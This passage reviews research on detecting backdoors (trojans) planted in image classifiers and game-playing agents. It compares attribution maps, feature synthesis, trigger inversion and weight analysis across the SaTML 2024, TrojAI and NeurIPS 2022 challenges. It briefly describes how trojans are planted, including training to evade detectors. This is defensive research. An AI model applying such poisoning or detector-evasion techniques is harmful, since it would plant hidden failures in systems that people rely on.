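Losing to the edge detector is harder to interpret. A map might respond strongly to the trojan and still lose because it is sparse or signed. The edge detector also does better on some images than others, since a striped clownfish stands out more in an edge map of a clear sky than in one of a gravel path. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the ten losing methods are insensitive to the trojan. To test that, a researcher could map the same image with a clean network. If the patch were equally bright in both maps,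 the trojan would not explain its brightness. Pang and colleagues made a similar comparison when they measured how much adding a trigger changes a heatmap.

The paper's abstract says that attribution methods "regularly fail to identify bugs". The experiment doesn't support a claim that strong, because nobody in it tried to identify a bug from a map. The project page says more cautiously that some methods beat the edge detector, though not by much, and that the small margin doesn't necessarily make them useless.

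The ranking agrees only partly with earlier localization results. Lin and colleagues had tested occlusion on trojaned networks in 2020, although the benchmark paper says no previous evaluation of attribution on debugging tasks had included it. Occlusion did poorly in their study on large triggers in random positions, but it came first here on patches of about the same size. Differences in cover size, step size or scoring could explain this. Guided Grad-CAM, which did well in both their study and BackX, didn't beat the edge detector here. Neither did integrated gradients, although Yang and colleagues had found it and its variants fairly reliable. Most consistently across studies, methods that cover or replace parts of the image do fairly well when researchers include them.

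### Asking people to name the trigger

The paper's second test was closer to discovering an unknown trigger. The tools received the trojaned network and the target class, along with the source class if the trojan needed one, but no triggered images. They had to generate images that would help a person recognize the trigger.

The researchers tested seven existing methods. Four were versions of feature visualization, which repeatedly adjusts an image to raise the activation of a chosen neuron. Two used the output neuron for the target class, and two used inner neurons that contribute to it. In each pair, one version built the image from Fourier waves and the other used a small network called a CPPN, which computes a color for each pixel position. The fifth method, TABOR, is a form of trigger inversion, the approach that many TrojAI entrants used. The sixth optimizes the pixels of an adversarial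 patch. The seventh, robust feature-level adversaries, optimizes a patch by adjusting the internal activations of an image generator, so that the patch looks more like a real object.

They also introduced two variants of this last method. RFLA-Gen retrains the generator itself to produce many different patches. SNAFUE searches 265,457 natural images for those that the target network represents most similarly to the synthetic patches. It returns real photographs, which are easier to describe than synthetic images.

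Each method produced 100 images for each trojan, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's objective. They surveyed 1,000 people in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw the images from one method, and the tenth saw images from all nine. For every trojan, participants chose which of eight options the images most resembled, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

No single method led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. SNAFUE, the two generator-based methods, and the CPPN visualization of the target class did best. TABOR and the Fourier visualizations did worst. Visualizations of inner neurons were less informative than those of the output neuron, perhaps because many neurons together represent a trigger and many of those the researchers visualized had little to do with it. The group that saw images from every method did better than the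 others, but not by a statistically significant margin.

The record that later contestants had to beat was 49%. If some participants recognized the trigger and the rest guessed at random, the share k who recognized it satisfies

k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49

which gives k ≈ 0.42. This is only a rough guide because people don't guess at random. The TABOR images looked like noise, but the researchers suspect that the noise sometimes resembled the correct option slightly more than the others. In such cases, a method gets credit for a trigger that it didn't find.

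Other features of the survey probably lowered the scores. Participants didn't know how the methods worked or what distortions to expect. One of the fork images had something like a pile of spaghetti in the middle and gray stripes like the tines of a fork in the background, and respondents chose "bowl". Casper told Filan that someone used to these images would probably have paid more attention to the stripes, and that the results were probably a floor on average. Colleagues whom Casper quizzed informally got about two out of four right, which is too few answers to show whether expertise helps.

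None of the methods convincingly succeeded on style triggers. CLIP, a model that measures how well images and descriptions match, did worse than the human participants when it replaced them.

Even a recognizable image doesn't prove that a network has a trojan, because adversarial patches can also force a chosen class on clean networks. In *DISTIL*, Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues (2025) warn that trigger inversion may similarly recover an ordinary adversarial pattern instead of the planted trigger. Their method uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to guide the search for the trigger and needs no clean data.

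### Comparing the two tests

The 2023 paper concludes that feature synthesis can "do more with less" than attribution. Feature synthesis had less to work with because it received no triggered images, but it is unclear whether it did more, since the two tests measured different things.

| | Attribution test | Feature-synthesis test |
|---|---|---|
| What the tool received | The network, the target class and an image with the trigger | The network, the target class and sometimes the source class |
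| Trojans | Patches only | All 12 |
| Networks | ResNet-50 and VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
| Judge | The true mask | 100 people for each method |
| Score | Correlation with the mask | Share of correct answers out of eight options |

A correlation of, say, 0.3 cannot be converted into a percentage of correct answers. The researchers could have shown participants attribution maps with the same eight options, but they would also have needed a group that saw the stamped photographs without maps. That group would probably have answered almost perfectly, because the smiley emoji is plainly visible in the photograph, so heatmaps would have had little room to improve the result.

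Testing attribution maps on natural-object trojans, such as the one triggered by a fork, would be more informative. If the network labels a photograph of a crowded dinner table "cicada", any of a dozen objects might be responsible, and a good map could narrow them down. The attribution test left out these trojans, so it covered only triggers that a person could find without a map.

The feature-synthesis test was also easier than a real investigation in one respect, because the tools were given the target class. Someone checking an ImageNet classifier for trojans would have to consider 1,000 classes, and all nine methods would produce images for the clean classes too.

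*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* lists further limitations. The results come from only 12 trojans and one multiple-choice format. Trojans also tend to create a strong link between the trigger and the output, so finding them may be much easier than finding ordinary bugs. The researchers say it is unclear how strongly failing the benchmark counts against a tool.

### The SaTML 2024 competition

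The benchmark became a competition at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. The rules appear in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*. Contestants submitted ten images or other media, such as captions, for each of the 12 trojans, and the organizers then surveyed 100 people, as before. To win $4,000, a contestant had to beat the 49% record. A separate challenge offered $1,000 for each of four secret natural-object trojans in the same network, split among everyone who identified that trojan. Contestants could use any method but had only one guess per trojan.

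The organizers expected generated images to do well. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition* suggests highly regularized visualizations, which are images strongly constrained to look natural, and says captions are also welcome.

The competition report features four entries, listed here in their final order on the main challenge:

1. RFLA-Gen2, by Jieun Yun and colleagues, retrains an image generator to produce patches that force the target class but don't resemble it. It also looks for classes that the trojaned network confuses with the target class and a clean network does not. It set a new record.
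2. FEUD, by Moore and Shriver and two colleagues, first optimizes a rough patch, with a penalty for resembling the target class. A CLIP-based program then describes the patch in words, and a diffusion model uses the patch and the description to make a more realistic picture.
3. TextCAVs, by Angus Nicolson, produces a list of words instead of pictures.
4. Prototype Generation, by Arush Tagade and Jessica Rumbelow, optimizes an image's pixels directly with few constraints. Its creators worried that stronger constraints would produce sensible-looking images that misrepresent what the network has learned.

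None of these entries used attribution maps, but TextCAVs also relies on gradients. It trains a linear layer to convert CLIP's representation of a word into a direction v in the target network's internal activations a. The sensitivity of class c to that word is

∇f_c(a) · v

where f_c is the class score. The result is positive if moving the activations toward the concept would raise the score. Nicolson computed this for the trojaned network and for an ordinary ImageNet network, and ranked the words by the difference. Suppose that the "drum" class has a sensitivity of 0.9 to "drumstick" in both networks, while its sensitivity to "carrot" is 0.4 in the trojaned network and 0 in the ordinary one. The difference is 0 for "drumstick" and 0.4 for "carrot", so "carrot" ranks higher.

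TextCAVs scores words instead of pixels, including words for things that don't appear in any of the investigator's images. It can work when the gradient responds to an absent trigger, as it did for the toy trojan s·t on a clean image of the source class. The investigator still has to think of the right word or get it from a language model, which Nicolson used to suggest words related to each ImageNet class.

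The secret trojans were a better test of discovery than the survey because contestants had to name the trigger without a list of options. The organizers had disclosed the target classes. Casper and colleagues report these guesses:

| | Spoon → lawn mower | Carrot → drum | Chair → coho salmon | Potted plant → punching bag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 24.2% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 40.0% |
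| RFLA-Gen2 | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
| TextCAVs | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
| FEUD | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| Prototype Generation | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| SNAFUE | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |

Fifteen of the 20 guesses were right, counting "flowerpot" as correct, as the organizers did. Four of the five entries identified the chair, even though that trojan worked on fewer than one image in five. This success rate is much higher than one might expect from the survey results, but MIT CSAIL lists only successful entries, so the overall rate may have been lower.

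In some of its wrong guesses, SNAFUE may have found associations that the network learned from clean data. Boxing gloves often appear next to punching bags, for example, and a barrel looks something like a drum. This is a practical example of Khaddaj and colleagues' point that a planted feature can be indistinguishable from a natural one. The two entries with perfect scores both compared the trojaned network with a clean one, which helps to separate planted associations from natural ones. Clean ImageNet classifiers are easy to download, but someone investigating a custom-built model might have nothing to compare it with.

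Style triggers remained unidentified. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be unable to interpret them or that crowdworkers may be unable to recognize them. Many of the tools also search for the wrong kind of trigger. In Carnegie Mellon University's *Meet the Trojan Hunting SEI Researchers Improving Computer Vision*, David Shriver describes FEUD's main goal as finding patches, small sections of images that make a model misbehave. A style trigger, such as a jellybean texture, covers the whole photograph.

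### Can a tool that needs data discover a trojan?

Casper's more general objection to using attribution for this purpose would apply even to perfect maps. No map can highlight a trigger that is missing from the investigator's data, and if an input does contain the trigger, the investigator can look at that input and see what the network did with it. Casper told Filan that for images with glaring triggers, analyzing the data directly would probably be simpler and better. The 2023 paper also cites an earlier study in which example images helped people more than attribution maps did.

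Giving a tool triggered images seemed to Filan a strange way to approach trojan detection, though Filan found it embarrassing that the methods couldn't pick out a cartoon smiley face. Filan also doubted that feature synthesis should be expected to find trojans, because even if a network has learned to label pictures of one grinning face "dog", the easiest way to generate something it calls a dog is still to generate a dog. Casper agreed that these searches aren't exhaustive and would probably miss the most insidious failures.

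The distinction between tools that need data and tools that don't is also blurry. The most successful generators were trained on large collections of photographs to make realistic images. Casper conceded to Filan that such a generator might not be much better than its training data for recovering trojans. SNAFUE depends on data even more directly, because it can return only images from its collection. When the researchers added the four patch triggers to that collection, SNAFUE included the right one among its top ten images for only two of the four trojans.

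Attribution can also aid discovery by guiding a search. The 2023 paper acknowledges that researchers have used attributions over words to decide how to alter a text until a language model fails. Because this produces new text, the method isn't limited to the original dataset, although it searches only near the starting text. Casper also thinks attribution can help establish accountability, for example by checking whether a hiring system rejected an applicant because of race, where the investigator already has the input.

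Casper's objection is strongest for the smiley emoji, which appears in no ordinary photograph, and weaker for natural objects such as spoons, which already appear in ImageNet. If one in 1,500 images in ImageNet's 50,000-image validation set contained a spoon, the same share of training images that the researchers relabeled for each natural object among the 12 public trojans, there would be about 33 such images. At a success rate of 24.2%, the trojaned network would label about eight of them "lawn mower". An investigator could find these by collecting every image that the trojaned network labels "lawn mower" and a clean network does not. If the eight photographs showed place settings, they might also have forks, bowls and napkins in common, and attribution maps could help show which object the network had used.

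## Attribution entries in competitions to classify whole models

The SaTML contestants knew that the network had trojans and which classes the trojans targeted. Someone who downloads a model usually knows neither, and first has to find out whether it has a trojan. TrojAI's entrants had to write software that decided this without human help, so an attribution map was useful there only if a program could interpret it.

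### How TrojAI tested detectors

IARPA launched the TrojAI program in 2020 to develop software that can quickly and accurately detect trojans in finished AI systems before deployment (IARPA, *TrojAI*). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained most of the models and scored the entries, using a procedure that Reese and colleagues describe in the final report.

Each round had a task, such as classifying traffic signs, and three sets of models. Teams received the training set, with labels showing which models had trojans. NIST kept the test set on its own server, ran the teams' software on it and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It also kept a holdout set to check whether teams had overfitted to the test set by submitting repeatedly. The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. NIST released fewer training models in later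 rounds to encourage more general methods, and only 11 in one round on language models.

Entries ran without internet access or supervision, which ruled out the usual way of using a heatmap, where a person looks for something odd. Reese and colleagues explain that if teams had received the test models, people could have studied how the models behaved and solved the problem by hand.

For each model, an entry gave a probability p that the model had a trojan. NIST first ranked entries by cross-entropy, which is the average over all models of −ln(p) for a trojaned model and −ln(1 − p) for a clean one. Lower is better, and an entry that always gives p = 0.5 scores 0.69. A clean model adds a term of 2.3 to the average if p = 0.9 and 6.9 if p = 0.999, so a few confident mistakes can ruin the score of a good detector. One entry in the second round had an AUC of 0.71, well above chance, but a cross-entropy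 of 6.19.

Teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities, and NIST eventually made AUC the main measure. AUC depends only on how a detector ranks models, but a buyer with a single model has nothing to rank and needs a threshold, so a high AUC doesn't guarantee a usable answer.

### Turning maps into features

The toy trojan s·t showed that a gradient can respond to a trigger that is absent from the image. A real network would mix this signal with gradients from everything else it has learned, so a person would probably see nothing unusual in one map. But a program can make maps of many clean images for every class, reduce them to a list of numbers, and look for a pattern in the numbers.

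The numbers mean little without a comparison. One option is to compare the classes within a single network, assuming that a trojan makes its target class stand out. The other is to collect the same numbers from many networks known to be clean or trojaned and train a second classifier to tell the two groups apart.

### NeuronInspect

Huang, Alzantot and Srivastava (2019), in *NeuronInspect*, chose to compare classes within a network. They expected the map for the target class to highlight little besides the place where the trigger would go, and to look much the same for every image. Their method has five steps:

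1. Compute a map for every class on several clean images, using a method much like guided backpropagation.
2. Add up the absolute values in each map, which gives its total brightness.
3. Apply a Laplacian filter, which responds where a pixel differs from its neighbors, and add up the absolute values again. Scattered maps score higher than compact ones.
4. Reduce each map to bright and dark pixels, and count the pixels where the maps of different images disagree.
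5. Combine the three measures in a weighted sum for each class, and flag any class whose sum is unusually low.

To decide whether a class's sum is unusually low, the method computes an anomaly index, which is the sum's distance from the median divided by the median of all such distances. If five classes score 44, 43, 41, 40 and 30, the median is 41 and the distances are 3, 2, 0, 1 and 11. The median distance is 2, so the last class has an anomaly index of 11/2 = 5.5. An index above 2 raises an alarm.

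In the fourth step, Huang and colleagues use the XOR operation to count disagreements between maps. For two maps, XOR marks the pixels that are bright in only one. The XOR of three identical maps is the map itself instead of a blank map, so the formula measures disagreement as intended only for an even number of images.

In the published results on German traffic signs, NeuronInspect identified the right target class, and no other, for all 20 trojaned networks, with anomaly indexes between 3.04 and 4.03. *Neural Cleanse*, the trigger inversion method, did so for 11 of the 20 and missed all four networks with the largest trigger. NeuronInspect took about 54 seconds per network, a tenth of the time Neural Cleanse took. It also detected a faint trigger that covered the whole image, but only barely, with an index of 2.24.

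Most of the signal came from the maps' similarity across images. When Huang and colleagues tried each measure alone on one trojaned network, neither total brightness nor smoothness detected anything. Similarity alone flagged the right class but also two clean ones, and adding the other two measures removed those false alarms. This result fits the s·t model and suggests that NeuronInspect would do worse on a trigger that can appear anywhere, since no single place would stay bright across images.

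The false alarm rate is almost unknown. The main results include only two clean networks, one for traffic signs and one for handwritten digits. The method flagged neither, but with so few tests the false alarm rate could still be as high as 78% at the 95% confidence level. Huang and colleagues also weighted the three measures differently for the two datasets, and someone with a suspicious model and no known trojan to tune on would have no obvious way to choose the weights.

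### SRI's counterfactual attributions

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020) instead trained a second classifier in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*. They work at SRI International, a research institute that was one of TrojAI's main contractors. Their method scores the neurons in the network's last hidden layer instead of pixels. They call these attributions counterfactual because the scores explain a class that the network did not predict.

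For each class, the method scores every neuron's contribution to that class on clean images and averages the scores. It then sets the highest-scoring neurons to twice the layer's maximum activation, starting with a few and adding more, and records how the network's accuracy falls. If a trigger works through a few neurons, activating them should imitate the trigger and send most images to the target class.

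Suppose the correct class leads the target class by 10 points and the forced activation is 8. In a trojaned network, one neuron with a weight of 2 into the target class adds about 16 points, enough to change the answer. In a clean network where the largest weights are 0.3, each neuron adds about 2.4 points, so changing the answer takes five neurons. Accuracy therefore drops after fewer neurons are forced in the trojaned network. This example ignores the neurons' original activations and their effect on other classes.

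The second classifier takes these accuracy curves, one per class, as a set, so their order doesn't matter and the number of classes can vary between networks. It learns from labeled networks which curves suggest a trojan.

Clean images can reveal the trigger's neurons only if those neurons are active on clean images too. Sikka and colleagues found that the neurons that mattered most on triggered images also scored highly for the target class on clean ones, apparently because they respond to both the trigger and ordinary features. They also argue that an attacker who wants a trigger to survive small changes will concentrate its effect in a few neurons, though their proof covers a simplified two-class case.

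Attribution in the final layer is close to weight analysis. A class score is usually a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's activations, so the gradient for a neuron with activation zᵢ is its weight wᵢ, and gradient times activation is wᵢ·zᵢ. Integrated gradients gives the same result if the baseline activations are zero. Reese and colleagues describe a detector from the University of California San Diego that, without running any images, adds up the weights leading into each class and looks for a class with an unusually large total.

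The table compares AUCs on TrojAI's first three rounds, all of which used traffic sign classifiers. The first two columns of results come from Sikka and colleagues, who tested on a held-out tenth of the public training models, and the last two come from the final report. For counterfactual attributions, the table gives the best of four variants.

| Round | Counterfactual attributions | Neural Cleanse | SRI's trigger inversion | Purdue's trigger inversion |
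|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | not listed | 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Sikka and colleagues' best variants outperformed Cassandra, a detector based on adversarial perturbations, by 0.90 to 0.88 in the first round, 0.76 to 0.59 in the second and 0.72 to 0.71 in the third. Cassandra was slightly ahead on a simpler set of handwritten digit networks. Only the second-round result supports the abstract's claim of consistent 10% gains over the best existing methods.

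The second round was harder because it added color filters, source-class triggers, more classes and many more architectures. Sikka and colleagues broke down their results on it, using one of the weaker variants:

| Trojans in the second round | AUC |
|---|---|
| Polygon patches | 0.83 |
| Color filters | 0.65 |
| Trigger works on all classes | 0.95 |
| Trigger works on two source classes | 0.63 |
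| Trigger works on one source class | 0.55 |

The result for one source class is indistinguishable from guessing because the AUC varied by about 0.06 between random splits. As in the toy model s·t, the signal may appear only on images of the source class, and a network in this round could have up to 25 classes. If only one image in 25 carries the signal, averaging over all images nearly erases it.

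SRI's public code for the competition, part of the Trinity toolkit, contains two pipelines. One uses attributions as described above. The other searches for polygons and color filters that change the network's predictions, and passes the results to its own trained classifier. By the final report, SRI's featured method for image classifiers was TopoTrigger, another trigger inversion method, so SRI got better results on images by searching for the trigger than by using the attribution approach it had developed. TopoTrigger favors candidate triggers made of few connected pieces, generates a varied set of them, and trains a classifier on their shape, color and effect on the network.

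### Jacobians of game-playing agents

Attribution did much better in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn rewards. In two TrojAI rounds, agents moved through a simulated world containing lava that they should avoid. SRI's detector for these rounds uses the Jacobian, which is the table of all the derivatives

∂fₐ/∂xᵢ

where xᵢ is one number in the agent's observation and fₐ is either the score of one action or the agent's estimate of how good its situation is. This is the input gradient computed for every output instead of one class. An agent with 100 inputs and three possible actions would have 400 derivatives for each observation.

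The detector collects observations from ordinary play, with no trigger present, and computes the Jacobian for each. It adds a measure of how undecided the agent is between actions and feeds everything to a neural network trained on agents known to be clean or trojaned. The order of the observations doesn't matter, as with SRI's accuracy curves.

Reese and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 in the first environment. In the second, which varied the layout, the detector reached 0.98 without tuning. (Their results table lists 1.00 for SRI in both rounds, perhaps from other submissions.) This is the strongest result for attribution in TrojAI, although the first environment was easy for other methods too. A detector based on simple weight statistics scored 0.99 there and 0.95 in the second.

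The detector can work without the trigger because planting a trojan also changes how an agent responds to ordinary situations. In one example from the final report, a clean agent's attributions count against moving into the lava, but a trojaned agent's do not. If these trojans had behaved like the ReLU toy trojan, which is flat on clean inputs, the Jacobian would have missed them.

The detector needs labeled reference agents because a table of derivatives has no natural dividing line between normal and suspicious. An agent might fail to steer away from lava because it was badly trained, not because it has a trojan. The second classifier has to learn which differences come with trojans from examples that resemble the agent under investigation. This requirement was easier to meet here than for image classifiers, probably because agents in the same game have the same kinds of observations and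 the same actions.

A related method, *TRIGS* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2024), needs reference models but no clean inputs. It starts from random noise and generates images that maximize or minimize each class score. A second classifier then checks the whole set for traces of a trigger, including images made for classes that the trojan doesn't target. This resembles feature visualization, except that a program interprets the images. Hussein and colleagues suggest that a defender without labeled models could train a small number of clean and trojaned ones.

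### Trigger inversion and weight analysis

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew. It achieved acceptable scores in more than half of the rounds, and the Purdue team's AUC was at least 0.90 in every round the final report lists for that team, including image, text and object-detection rounds.

The main drawback is how long the search takes. Each picture given to an object detector can contain many objects, and a trojan could confuse many classes, so there are far more combinations to try. Existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model in the tenth round, which had a limit of 10 minutes. Purdue's team cut this to a few hundred seconds by testing only the most promising pairs of classes and gradually dropping unpromising locations.

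Weight analysis takes much less compute because it never runs the model. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) describe a simple method in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They subtract the weights of a common starting model from those of the model under investigation, rescale the differences, and select the 1,000 weights that best separate clean from trojaned models in the training set. A logistic regression then combines the 1,000 numbers into a probability that the model is trojaned.

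| Round | Task | Linear weight classifier (AUC) | Best competing entry (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image classification | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The competing scores for rounds 10 and 13 match those of Purdue's trigger inversion, and the score for round 16 matches that of SRI's entry, apparently the Jacobian detector. Huster and colleagues attribute their failure in round 13 to differences in data and triggers between the training and test models. Trigger inversion did better, presumably because it tests each model's behavior instead of comparing its weights with those of past examples.

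The linear classifier generally needs about 50 labeled models of the same architecture. Reese and colleagues suggest that weight analysis works best on smaller models because a large network has spare capacity, which lets a trojan spread over many small changes that blend into the normal variation between weights.

Detectors can also combine derivatives with trigger inversion. SRI recorded how a model's weights would change in response to candidate triggered inputs, and used summaries of those gradients as features. On the eleventh round, these features gave an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.68 for summaries of the weights themselves. On the thirteenth, they gave only 0.51. The candidates may not have activated the trojans there, in which case the gradients would have contained little evidence of them.

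### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Unlike TrojAI, the Trojan Detection Challenge, held at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2022, used trojans designed to be as hard to detect as possible. Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues (*The Trojan Detection Challenge*, 2023) started with clean networks and, while planting each trojan, penalized the network for becoming distinguishable from a clean one. They also trained each network to ignore patterns that only resembled its trigger. The networks classified small images, and the triggers were patches or patterns blended into the whole image.

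Besides detecting trojans, contestants could try to name a trojan's target class or mark where its trigger would go. The trigger-marking task used only networks with patch triggers and gave contestants no triggered images.

| Task | Measure | Best entry | Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the trojan | AUC | 99.98% | 73.7% |
| Name the target class | Accuracy | 98.6% | 55.7% |
| Mark the trigger's position and shape | Overlap | 28.4% | 6.6% |

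Detection was nearly perfect, but trigger reconstruction was poor. An overlap of 28.4% means finding about 44% of the trigger if the marked region and the trigger are the same size. In the benchmark of Ya and colleagues, LIME found about 99% of a square trigger, but it was run on an image that contained the trigger.

The winner of the detection task computed summary statistics for each layer's weights and trained simple models on them. Other leading teams used trigger inversion, and most winning entries used different methods for different types of network. Mazeika and colleagues mention no entry based on attribution maps in their overview of the methods.

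In a final round, the organizers planted trojans using a contestant's method for evading detection. The top two entries still achieved AUCs of 100%, and one of them was a neural network that took the classified model's weights as input. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 60.3%. A trojan that evades well-known detectors can therefore be easy for a new detector to find, at least when the detector can learn from labeled examples of the same attack.

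Huster and colleagues later tried their linear classifier on the challenge's networks, where it at first did badly, with AUCs of 0.44 on traffic signs and 0.54 on handwritten digits. These networks had started from random weights, so there was no common starting model to subtract. A network's hidden neurons can also be in any order without changing its output, so the same position in two networks may hold unrelated weights. Sorting the weights within each layer's arrays by size solved most of this problem and raised the AUCs to 0.90 and 0.87.

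### Natural trojans and false alarms

Reese and colleagues use "natural trojans" to mean exploitable shortcuts that a network learns without anyone planting them. For example, if most training pictures of cows show grass, the network may label anything on grass "cow".

Natural trojans cause false alarms because the detectors look for effects that a planted trojan and a learned shortcut can both produce. If a model relies on grass to recognize cows, trigger inversion may find a small green patch that makes the model label many pictures "cow". Forcing a few neurons that respond to grass to high activations could make accuracy fall as quickly as it does for a planted trigger. NeuronInspect might flag the "cow" class if the attribution map for that class stayed bright along the bottom of every image. NIST tried to limit the problem by training accurate models that resist adversarial examples,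 but teams still had to filter out false alarms.

Purdue's team built a filter called Ex-Ray to distinguish injected triggers from natural ones. It starts with a trigger that another detector has found, such as one that makes the model label pictures of Alex as "Brian". Ex-Ray looks for the smallest set of neurons that distinguishes the two people, meaning that swapping those neurons' activations between their pictures also swaps the labels. It then finds the neurons that distinguish Alex's clean pictures from the same pictures with the trigger. If the two sets overlap heavily, the trigger probably resembles a real difference between the two people, such as the shape of Brian's nose, and Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of three detectors by 2% to 41%.

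As with run-time defenses, false alarms matter more when trojans are rare. If a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones, nine in ten of its alarms would be correct in TrojAI, but fewer than one in 100 would be correct if one in 1,000 downloaded models had a trojan.

Some of those false alarms might still be useful. TrojAI labeled a model as trojaned only if the organizers had planted a trojan in it, but Reese and colleagues point out that attackers could also exploit natural trojans, which nobody planted. A natural trojan is a false alarm for a buyer checking whether a supplier sabotaged the model, but not for one checking whether the model is safe to use.

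## Blind tests where the auditor does not know the flaw

Many of TrojAI's detectors were trained on labeled models, but an auditor with one suspicious model may not know whether to look for a sticker, a style or a gap in the training data. Several studies recreate this situation by planting a flaw in a model and testing whether attribution maps reveal it to a person or program that hasn't been told what the flaw is.

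### Comparing a suspect model with normal ones

*Auditing Visualizations* (Denain and Steinhardt, 2022) defines an anomalous model as one that differs from a reference set of normal models. It tests 24 anomalous ResNet-50 image classifiers against a reference set of 12 normal ones. Some of the anomalous models have trojans. Others rely unusually heavily on object shape, were trained on images altered to fool the network (adversarial training), or were trained on incomplete data.

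A program, not a person, measured the distance between the maps that a method produced for different models. The method passed if it gave anomalous models different maps from normal ones. This test needs a reference set of normal models because any two networks trained from different random starting weights will have somewhat different maps. For example, if the normal models' maps of the same images differ from one another by 0.20 to 0.25, a suspect whose maps differ from theirs by 0.40 stands out, but one at 0.24 does not.

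Attribution maps and other visualizations revealed stark anomalies, such as shape bias and adversarial training, but were poor at revealing subtle ones, such as incomplete data. This makes sense because adversarial training changes how a network responds to almost every image, while missing data may affect only a few classes. Trojans are similarly subtle on clean images.

Denain and Steinhardt also tested whether the methods could identify the inputs responsible for the unusual behavior. A trojaned model's maps should differ most from the normal models' maps on images that contain the trigger, but the methods generally failed to distinguish those images from others.

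The localization benchmarks, where some methods marked a patch almost perfectly, measure a different property of a map, so their results need not conflict with this one. A 20×20 patch covers 0.8% of a 224×224 image, so even if a trojan changed every patch pixel in the map from 0 to 1, a distance averaged over all pixels would rise by only 0.008. In the example above, that is much less than the normal variation between models. A normal network may also highlight the patch, which would make the difference even smaller.

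### Planting a hospital tag

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted flaws that work much like triggers. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. In each case, they added a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class.

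A network's reliance on a signal was measured in the same way as an attack success rate. A network counted as spurious if this rate was above 85%, and as normal if it was below 10% for every signal and class.

Unlike the training images in an ordinary trojan attack, these X-rays were labelled correctly, as were the cats onto which Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats. A network that has seen the tag on every X-ray from one age group may rely on the tag and do badly on untagged X-rays from that group. A plain accuracy test could then expose the flaw, whereas a trojan is designed to pass one.

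Adebayo and colleagues tested the input gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. They compared maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. There were four measures:

- **Known signal:** the similarity between a spurious network's map of a tagged image and an ideal map that marks only the tag. Higher is better.
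- **Unknown signal:** the similarity between the spurious and normal networks' maps of an untagged image. If it is high, the map gives an auditor no reason for concern, so lower is better.
- **False alarm:** the similarity between the two networks' maps of a tagged image. Lower is better.
- **False alarm against the ideal map:** the similarity between a normal network's map of a tagged image and the map that marks only the tag. Lower is better.

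These are the results for the tag, averaged over the three tasks:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| Unknown signal | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.68 |
| False alarm | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| False alarm against the ideal map | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

The first and last rows are the most informative pair. For the input gradient, the spurious network's maps scored 0.62 against the ideal map, and those of a normal network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.58. On dog photographs, the normal network's maps scored higher, at 0.76 compared with 0.71. An auditor who saw a bright tag in one of these maps would therefore learn little about whether the network used it. This result supports the worry that some maps highlight a patch simply because it has sharp edges. The ImageNet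 trojan benchmark lacked this comparison with a clean network.

Guided backpropagation was the best method for a known signal but the worst on the other three measures. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods like it produce nearly the same map even when the network's upper layers change, so its map would outline a tag in any network.

The blurred background was hard to detect even when it was known. The four methods' maps were only weakly similar to the ideal map, with average scores between 0.21 and 0.26. A blur removes edges instead of adding them and has no compact bright part, much like the image filters on which pixel-based detection failed in MISA.

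### Disputed measures

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reliably reveal an unknown signal. The results for guided backpropagation clearly support this. For the other three methods, though, the similarity is about 0.37, which is weak on the paper's own scale, so the spurious network's maps looked quite different from the normal network's. That difference matters only if it is larger than the difference between the maps of two normal networks. The main tables don't include that comparison, but the 12 reference models in *Auditing Visualizations* provide it.

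Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply directly in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, arguing that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. They tested the measures on an ideal heatmap method that marks a planted stripe perfectly and a useless one that returns random noise. On the known-signal measure, the ideal method scored 1.000 and the useless one scored 0.965. On the unknown-signal measure, the ideal method scored 0.991 and the useless one scored 0.996. The test used small, simple images of shapes, so the scores may separate good maps from bad ones better on X-rays. But a score of 0.65 evidently can't be judged without knowing what a useless map would score on the same images.

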